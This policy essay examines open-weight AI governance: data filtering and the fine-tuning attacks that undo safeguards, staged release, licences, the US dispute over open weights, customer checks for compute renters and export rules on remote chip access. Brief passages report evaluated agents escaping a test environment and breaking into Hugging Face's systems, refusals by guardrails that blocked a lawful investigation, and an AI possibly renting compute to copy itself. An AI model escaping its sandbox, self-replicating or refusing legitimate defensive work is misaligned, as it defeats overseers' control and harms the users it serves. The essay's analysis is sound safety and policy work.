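In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used fairly harmless facts related to biological threats as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Software searched each document for terms on a blocklist and passed those with at least two to a small classifier, which judged whether the document was about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering used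 less than 1% of the compute that training did. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8 to 9% of the total.

The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge but did no better than chance on the unwanted subject when the test did not list possible answers. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about that subject, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text undid those later safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm and would not notice that they had disabled a safeguard.

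The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about one 1,800th as many tokens as the original training and ran on two chips for 17 hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do that much could cheaply do more. They hope that the scarcity of good data will limit attackers. The harmless stand-in and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous text should be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

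A filtered model can also use facts given to it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such documents can read them without a model's help. That is a fair reply for looking up facts, but it is less reassuring if a model is capable enough to combine many documents and work out why an experiment failed.

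*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) both extends and weakens this result. It used medical text as the stand-in and tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token removal as to undo "unlearning", a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Undoing the removal of whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning. The two studies measured recovery differently, but the gap suggests that the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for other subjects. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original compute, so filtering may protect models near the frontier less well.

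*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did. In larger models, the method achieved the same amount of protection with less loss of the knowledge worth keeping. All the models in these studies are at least a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, so the trend with size matters more than the multiple measured at any one size.

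Developers that don't want to lose the knowledge altogether can use modular training, which confines a subject to one part of the model. The developer deletes that part from the version it releases and could keep the full version for customers it has vetted. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) includes sample stories from a model that still wrote coherently after researchers removed such a part.

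Removing only part of the data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that cut. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. By that standard, hacking looks like a poor candidate for filtering, because it draws on the programming knowledge that makes a coding model useful, and GLM-5.3 improved at it through practice. Filtering is therefore mainly a defence against biological and chemical misuse of language models, although *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also applies the idea to biological models.

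### Releasing in stages, or not at all

If testing and filtering don't resolve the safety concerns, a developer can still delay the release. Axios reported that Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, during which only selected security partners could use the model, and only in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said that its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. It published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology firm noze, reports 94,403 downloads by 2 September.

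Eleven days is enough time to repair some software. But Z.ai announced its release date at the outset, before its partners had finished testing, so the delay served more to give notice of the release than to test whether it should go ahead. A stage in a release protects people only if a bad result can stop the next stage. A developer serious about this would publish in advance which results would make it hold back the weights.

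A developer can instead keep the weights and sell access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer keeps the controls it would lose on release, but those controls can also block lawful users. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A quick registration scheme for defenders would partly solve this problem, but it would not help those who cannot send their data to an outside company.

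A developer could also release a smaller model and withhold its strongest one. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, alongside the large one, and by early September it had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the large one. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but a smaller model may satisfy much of the demand. It would need its own worst-case tests.

### What licence terms can do

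A licence lets people use a model on certain conditions, but it doesn't physically stop them from breaking those conditions. If someone does, the developer can demand that they stop, and can sue if they refuse.

The GLM-5.3 licence copies the short, very permissive MIT licence almost word for word and adds one clause, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. A company must "pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model for any commercial purpose if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service business" and the group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. According to noze, the definition of such a business covers selling access to inference or fine-tuning in a way that gives customers meaningful control, but excludes services that merely forward requests and products with the model built into particular features.

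| User of GLM-5.3 | Does the review apply? |
|---|---|
| Cloud company in a group with revenue above $10 billion that sells access to models | Yes, even for its own commercial use |
| Inference platform in a group with lower revenue | No |
| Independent service that forwards requests to other hosts | No |
| Ordinary company running the model on rented chips | No |
| Person running the model at home | No |

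Only Z.ai can enforce the clause, because regulators and victims of attacks have no standing under the licence. Z.ai could easily detect violations, since platforms advertise the models they offer, but it might not win in court because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The clause also applies only to a handful of very large companies, which are the most likely to have abuse detection already. Someone who wants to misuse the model can go to a smaller host or download the weights.

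Outsiders also cannot tell what the review is for. Z.ai decides its scope and method, so the review might examine protection against misuse, or it might serve as a bargaining tool against large competitors. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text also leaves "affiliates" undefined, although the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. Z.ai may also lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption because of the clause.

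Other developers have moved toward both stricter and looser licences. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs an inference or fine-tuning service with Kimi K3, and the licence for another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, prohibits certain uses. Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. A term requiring every host, whatever its size, to screen for misuse and keep records would be more useful for safety than any of these. Enforcing it would still depend on a developer willing to pursue many small companies in many countries.

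### The dispute over restricting open weights

If a developer's own precautions fall short, governments can consider restricting releases. The question became urgent in the United States in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers of open-weight models.

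The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on one supplier and let customers keep control of their data. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent reviewers will find flaws a closed developer would miss. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

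Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

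Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic wants a ban on open-weight models, but they disagree over what should happen when a model fails a mandatory test. The developer of a closed model can add monitoring and try again, while the developer of an open model may have no remedy except to withhold the weights. The same rule would therefore burden open releases much more. This gives some force to Masnick's complaint, in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), that Anthropic's proposals would in effect restrict such models. Yet the unequal burden reflects a real difference, because only the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release.

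The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to make and distribute. If so, attackers would have the advantage even when both sides have the same model. Defenders are better placed in software because they can repair a flaw once they know of it, and an open model helped them in the Hugging Face investigation.

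Evidence on hacking has also shifted during the dispute. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not carry out the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. About a month later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had solved 105 tasks on ExploitGym, another test of writing attacks, compared with 36 for Kimi K3. OpenAI had signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

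Some critics of restricting open models, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Closed labs would gain from limits on open models. But Nvidia also has a financial interest, because it sells chips to those who run open models, and Amodei's first demand would cut its sales to China. Since both sides stand to profit, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

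A more practical objection is that restriction might fail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but doubts that limits on access would stop sophisticated attackers. An American rule would not bind a developer in Beijing, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start.

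A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models and rules out using it for compulsory licensing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and was relying on narrower steps such as bans on government purchases. For most open-weight models, the developer alone still decides whether to release the weights.

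## Identifying customers who rent AI chips

Once a developer has published a model's weights, many of the people who want to modify the model or offer it to others have to rent chips. The cloud provider normally can't see what they do with the chips, but it has to open an account for them and take their money, so it can find out who they are. Governments have long required banks to identify their customers, and a know-your-customer scheme for compute would put a similar duty on companies that rent out AI chips.

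### An order for 30,000 chips

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify who their customers were, which they had no duty to do at the time. They wanted officials to learn early who was training frontier models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls, which kept Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud.

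If a new company asks a provider for 30,000 H100s for 100 days, the provider first has to decide whether the order is large enough to require a check. Egan and Heim would set the threshold as a total number of operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to operations. But the result depends on how the customer uses the chips, which the provider cannot know beforehand. This order comes to 72 million chip-hours, which is about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation but 5.1 × 10^26 at the full 8-bit rating. A rule would have to fix the conversion or state the threshold in chip-hours. Egan and Heim also want the government to reassess the threshold periodically, since training keeps getting more efficient.

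If the order is above the threshold, the provider verifies the customer. It confirms from official registers that the company exists and that the person signing may act for it. It traces ownership through any parent companies to the people who ultimately own or control the business. It also asks what the chips are for. The answer is the weakest part of the check, because no register lists what a company plans to train. The provider can only judge whether the stated use fits the size of the order and, later, through workload classification, whether it fits the chips' activity.

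The provider then keeps a file with the identity documents, the source of payment and the chip-hours used. Egan and Heim propose that it report only customers who match "high-risk" profiles the government has specified, and that a new team in the Department of Commerce run the scheme. The government could also require providers to refuse a customer. Egan and Heim suggest barring companies on the Entity List from renting compute above the threshold, but they oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argue that a few chips would make no strategic difference and that a ban would push China to build up its own suppliers.

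They also point out that renting chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them, since a provider can end access at any time and nobody can recall an exported chip. This advantage is smaller for training than for inference, because a customer can save copies of a half-trained model and take them elsewhere before the provider acts. A check on a training run therefore needs to happen before the run starts.

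### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and six colleagues, treats customer checks as part of a larger job for compute providers. It assigns providers four roles, some of which require more of a business than others.

Securing AI systems means protecting data centers from physical attacks and hacking so that nobody steals model weights or training data. Customers want this protection anyway. Record keeping means storing high-level information about who used how much compute, most of which providers already collect for billing. These records help governments see trends and help investigators trace an incident to a person or company.

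Verification requires the provider to check actively that a customer is who it says it is, or that a developer has reported a training run as the law requires. Enforcement means limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives examples such as refusing to host an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Providers have a financial incentive not to enforce the rules, since they lose a paying customer with each refusal. A government that relied on providers for enforcement would therefore have to inspect them too.

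Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the underlying data.

Both papers focus on frontier training. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover inference, though they mention overseeing it as a possible later step. *Governing Through the Cloud* excludes services that offer ready-made models and concentrates on customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. As designed, the schemes therefore leave out much of the compute outside the frontier labs.

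### Where the comparison with banks fails

US banks must identify a customer before opening an account. If the customer is a company, they generally also identify the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. They keep records, report suspicious transactions to the government confidentially, and turn away customers they cannot identify. A version of each duty would also make sense for companies that rent out AI chips.

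Once an account is open, a cloud provider has less information than a bank for spotting misuse. A bank can see who sent a payment, who received it and how much it was, and investigators have learned from decades of cases which patterns suggest laundering. A cloud provider sees that a customer used eight chips for 37 hours, but there is no second party to the transaction and the bill doesn't show what the job was for. Providers asked to report "suspicious" use without being told what to look for would probably either report nothing or file a large number of useless reports.

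Money launderers also need the banking system, because the point of laundering is to make money usable within it. Someone who wants to misuse a model can buy a few chips instead of renting them in the cloud.

For very large orders, compute is easier to police than money. Even if all of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 had been for rent, they could have filled only about 530 orders of 30,000 chips at once. A small government office could know every customer of that size, which no financial regulator could realistically do.

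### American attempts to require checks

The US effort began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators arrived. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Department of Commerce to propose rules making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to also require reports when a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce set its own definition, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

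In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined the two. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a "customer identification program" covering every foreign customer, however small, and its ultimate owners. A provider that learned of a reportable training run would have had 15 days to tell Commerce.

Heim and colleagues saw the omission of American customers as the main gap, and recommended recording and validating domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale. SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required roughly that. Operators of computing clusters would have had to record the identity and business purpose of any customer, American or foreign, who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one.

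| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce's proposed rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | All, above a compute threshold | Foreign only, of any size | All who use enough compute to train a covered model |
| Main facts collected | Identity and signs of high risk | Identity, ultimate owners, means of payment | Identity, means of payment, business purpose |
| How long records last | For government and industry to settle | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
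| Reporting | High-risk customers, to the government | Foreign training runs of powerful models, to Commerce | Records to the state attorney general on request |
| Power to stop service | Government can have entities of concern refused | Provider refuses unverified customers; Commerce can restrict others | Provider must be able to shut down the customer's resources |

SB 1047 would have missed customers who used a smaller cluster for longer, because its duty to check customers depended on the cluster's speed. It defined a computing cluster as connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rating. A provider whose largest cluster had 40,000 H100s would have had no duty to check anyone, even though a customer renting 30,000 of them could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

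Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised it for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. The same objection applies to any customer check with a high compute threshold. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, dropped the clause on clusters.

### What the law requires now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposed rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Executive Order 13984 remained in force, so Commerce could still finalize the part about identifying foreign customers.

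No general duty to identify customers appears to have followed. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the US government to make cloud vendors screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Some narrower rules do apply. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve people and firms on the government's sanctions lists, which gives providers a reason to check customers' names against those lists. Export controls, including a November 2026 rule covered in the next section, restrict some dealings with China. A domestic customer who isn't on a sanctions list may face only the checks a provider makes to ensure it gets paid.

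### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft has argued for customer checks since its *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint published that May. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) describes a scheme for companies developing advanced AI, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. It also describes licences for powerful models and for the data centers that train and run them. That September, Smith (2023) told the US Senate that developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content".

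*AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a newer proposal from Microsoft, spreads the duty more widely and calls for checks at several points between the chip and the final user. Providers would identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities" and who ultimately controls that access. They would also watch for later signs that someone has taken over the account, is evading the rules or is seriously misusing the service. This continued monitoring addresses a weakness of checks made only at sign-up, which can't detect a later change in who controls the account.

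Customer checks are one of five steps in the plan. Another would require the government to test the most advanced models before release and let it stop dangerous ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from the testing to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. According to The News International, Smith presented customer checks at cloud providers as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models.

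It makes sense to check cloud customers when nobody controls the model itself, and a company that wants to serve a very large open-weight model to the public will usually need a cloud provider. But the two triggers for checks in Microsoft's paper, frontier-scale compute and "elevated access", fit open-weight models badly. Fine-tuning a downloaded model takes far less than frontier-scale compute, and the user doesn't need elevated access from anyone. Checks limited to those triggers would catch large users of open models but miss most others. Exempting open-weight models from testing would then leave a gap that the customer checks do not fill.

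Microsoft also stands to gain. It is one of the largest cloud providers, and open-weight models create demand for rented computers well beyond a few big AI developers, as The News International notes. Exempting these models from testing protects that demand. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, complains of "glaring double standards" in the five proposals and thinks the plan looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Whether customer checks would disadvantage smaller rivals depends on the threshold. Few small providers have enough chips to sell frontier-scale compute, so a high threshold would barely affect them. A low one would burden them far more than Microsoft, which can spread the cost of compliance staff over a much larger business.

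Another limit of customer checks is that they cannot settle whether a company should serve a known customer unless the law also says whom to refuse. Microsoft's dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, are an example. In June 2026 ByteDance was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to Constantin's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve the Chinese market directly. In November US lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing on reported talks about ByteDance's access to OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). Everyone in the dispute knew who the customer was, and the open question was whether Microsoft should serve it.

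### Three jobs put to the test

The value of a check depends heavily on the job. The table below uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The fine-tuning job is the earlier worked example, on a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a 10,000-token conversation with the same model takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP.

| Job | Chip time | FLOP | Relation to the threshold |
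|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 72 million chip-hours | 1.0 × 10^26 | Just above |
| Small fine-tuning job | 295 chip-hours | 4.2 × 10^20 | 240,000 times too small |
| One long conversation | A few chip-seconds | 1.4 × 10^15 | 70 billion times too small |

The scheme works well for the training run. Anthropic pays at most $6 an hour per chip to rent from xAI, and at that rate the order would cost about $430 million. No provider would make a sale of that size without meeting the buyer, so most of the checking would happen anyway. The scheme mainly adds a duty to trace the buyer's owners and tell the government. The buyer also has few other providers to choose from.

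The fine-tuning job would go unnoticed. As with the legal thresholds, a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover a great many harmless customers. The provider would have all their names but no way to tell which customers to worry about.

If investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, they could still use the names to find out who had rented it. The prospect of being found might also deter some people, though the names would help solve crimes more often than prevent them. These uses are a reason for a basic identity check on everyone who rents AI chips, about as strict as the one for opening a phone contract, with full checks on ownership and purpose only for large orders. Commerce's 2024 proposal came close to this for foreign customers.

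The scheme also fails to identify the people who use rented chips for inference. A customer running the 70-billion-parameter model would have to process about 700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, seven times the number in the OpenRouter study. Only a large inference platform would process that many. The cloud provider would verify the platform, a lawful business with a public website, but learn nothing about the thousands of people sending it requests. Microsoft's idea of checks at several points would help if governments applied it to platforms, but even knowing a user's real name doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful.

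### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** Egan and Heim argue that a threshold based on compute use reveals nothing new to the provider, which already knows how much each customer uses. They are right about the amount of compute, but the provider would also learn the customer's ownership and purpose, and the government would receive a report. Purpose is the most sensitive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI as well as rent out chips, so a start-up that explains its plans to its cloud provider may be telling a competitor. A law could require the provider to keep this information from its own AI teams, or let customers give it directly to the regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that foreign governments may hesitate to buy from American providers that report to Washington.

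**Cost to small providers.** A day of a compliance officer's time adds almost nothing to the cost of a $430 million contract, but it could equal much of the price of the fine-tuning job, which is about $1,800. Cost is therefore a serious objection only if the threshold is low. Smaller providers could share a verification service if competition law allows it. Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on this, because providers also need to exchange information to detect a customer who splits a large order among them.

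A customer may hide behind a shell company, a borrowed name or a stolen account. The usual answer to shell companies is to trace their ultimate owners. This works best on large orders, because a firm with no history and hundreds of millions of dollars to spend ought to attract questions. Egan and Heim also want providers to run fraud detection. A determined person will probably still get through with small orders, as happens with banks. Resellers can hide the customer without anyone lying, so the duty to identify customers has to fall on whichever company deals with the final user, and the chip owner needs a contractual right to inspect that company's records.

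Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, for instance to run more copies. Requiring every customer to be a verified legal entity would make this harder, but it would not stop a system that used a real company's account. This gives providers another reason to keep monitoring accounts after they open.

**Customers moving abroad.** Both papers recommend that other countries adopt similar checks, because a purely American scheme would lose its effect over time. Microsoft proposes a common international baseline for verifying customers and their owners, with shared triggers for closer checks, so that bad actors cannot seek out the country with the weakest rules. Until such an agreement exists, the objection that customers will move abroad is serious for small orders, which are easy to place elsewhere. It matters less for an order of 30,000 chips,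 because the United States can also apply its rules to American companies' data centers abroad.

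## Controlling rented compute in other countries

For a long time, US export law mostly let providers decide whether to serve a company renting AI chips if a customer check revealed that it belonged to a Chinese group. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence before data centers abroad supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

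### Why rental stayed open

BIS defined "export" with physical shipments in mind, so when cloud computing arrived, the agency had to decide whether letting a foreigner use a computer over a network counted as exporting the computer. BIS advised in January 2009 that it did not and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a machine in Germany receives the results of a calculation, but the machine stays in Germany.

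Controlling rented compute began to matter in October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could generally no longer import the chips, but they could rent them in a third country or in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes how this perceived "cloud loophole" came to Congress's attention.

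BIS asked for comments on the gap in 2023. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, replied that closing it completely would be premature. They proposed barring only Entity List companies from large amounts of compute. Providers would also tell Commerce twice a year how much compute they had contracted to each region, so that officials would notice a surge. The 2026 rule is much broader because it covers every company from the listed countries, whatever its record.

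### Who needs a licence

Suppose a neocloud in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 900 of them to a Dutch company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The seller needs a licence to ship chips for that purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS describes the requirement as applying to chips destined for a data center that serves such customers, so the other 4,100 chips may need a licence too. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute they provide to these customers.

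The seller's duty depends on whether it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, being aware that a use is highly probable counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking whom the neocloud serves.

A customer counts under the rule if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Dutch company with a parent in Shanghai therefore counts, but a French company does not count just because it employs a Chinese engineer. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to trace both direct and indirect ownership and control.

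If the neocloud signs up the Dutch company only after the chips arrive, the neocloud itself needs a licence, even though it had no part in the original export. US export law treats a new use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if nothing moves. BIS can therefore regulate the rental without declaring remote access an export. But the rule appears not to cover a data center in the United States that rents out its own chips, because it exports nothing.

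The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among them. If the neocloud supplied the Dutch company with 200 H100s at each of four linked sites, each site would be far below the threshold, but the total of 800 would exceed it. Unconnected data centers are not added together, so a customer who uses several providers might stay below the threshold at all of them. Splitting chips this way would hamper a large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips, much more than it would hamper inference.

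Data centers that were already serving such customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious only for operators that need more chips. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so some operators may dispute them.

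Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, need no licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security (a later section covers their other risks). The exemption would seem to help a company like ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations. It is also the hardest part of the rule to enforce. A provider can establish from documents that a customer is Chinese, but the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so a provider relying on the exemption needs some way of knowing what the chips are being used for.

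A separate part of the rule deals with diversion, the unauthorised passing on of chips. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

### What fits below the threshold

The licence requirement for data centers starts above 12,000,000 TPP. One H100 counts as 15,832 TPP, so 757 of them stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. About 330 of Google's TPUv7 chips, which are faster, would reach it.

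The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced, would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, about 66 times the new threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

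Even so, 757 chips can do a great deal. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation they deliver

757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows how long they would take to supply the compute for jobs and thresholds from earlier sections.

| Job or threshold | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 23 minutes |
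| Training DeepSeek-V3.2 (estimate) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Training Kimi K2.5 (estimate) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Nearly 11 years |

A patient company could therefore train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2 without a licence, although it would need more compute for experiments before the final run. Inference would be easier still, since the same chips could process about half a million tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, even at 10% utilisation.

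The gap arises because TPP measures speed. A customer can keep 757 chips for years without crossing the threshold. Egan and Heim's scheme for customer checks counts total operations instead, which would eventually catch a slow training run. But limiting speed is reasonable in a race between countries, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished.

### What the rule offers safety oversight

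BIS wants to keep computing power away from companies whose models might support foreign militaries and intelligence agencies. This goal only partly overlaps with safety oversight, which concerns what anyone does with a model, wherever they come from. A reckless developer in Switzerland could rent 10,000 chips without a licence, while a Chinese hospital group would need one to rent 1,000 chips for analysing medical scans.

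The rule could still help with safety oversight, because it makes companies collect information that few had reason to collect before. Exporters and data centers have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers. Licence applications should show who wants the chips and where. The exporters' reports will show where American-owned companies are placing chips in the five diversion-risk countries. Commerce could use this information to build a partial map of large clusters abroad and the companies that use them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, is part of the same department and could use the map to decide which developers to approach. The map would leave out customers from most of the world, anyone below the threshold, and nearly everything about what the models do.

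A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved buyers in China case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A licence for rented compute could similarly require the customer to report very large training runs or serious incidents. Such conditions would be the most direct way to use the rule for safety, but they would apply only to companies that need a licence.

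### Resellers and smuggled chips

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access because a foreign company can rent through someone else. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data center in Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

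Those two reports describe different conduct. Before November 2026, export rules did not generally stop a data center in Malaysia from serving a Chinese customer, but sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal. The Johor case also shows the weakness of checking only the company that signs the contract. Checking who owned Speedmatrix would have led to Singapore, and no one would have found Alibaba without asking whom Speedmatrix was working for.

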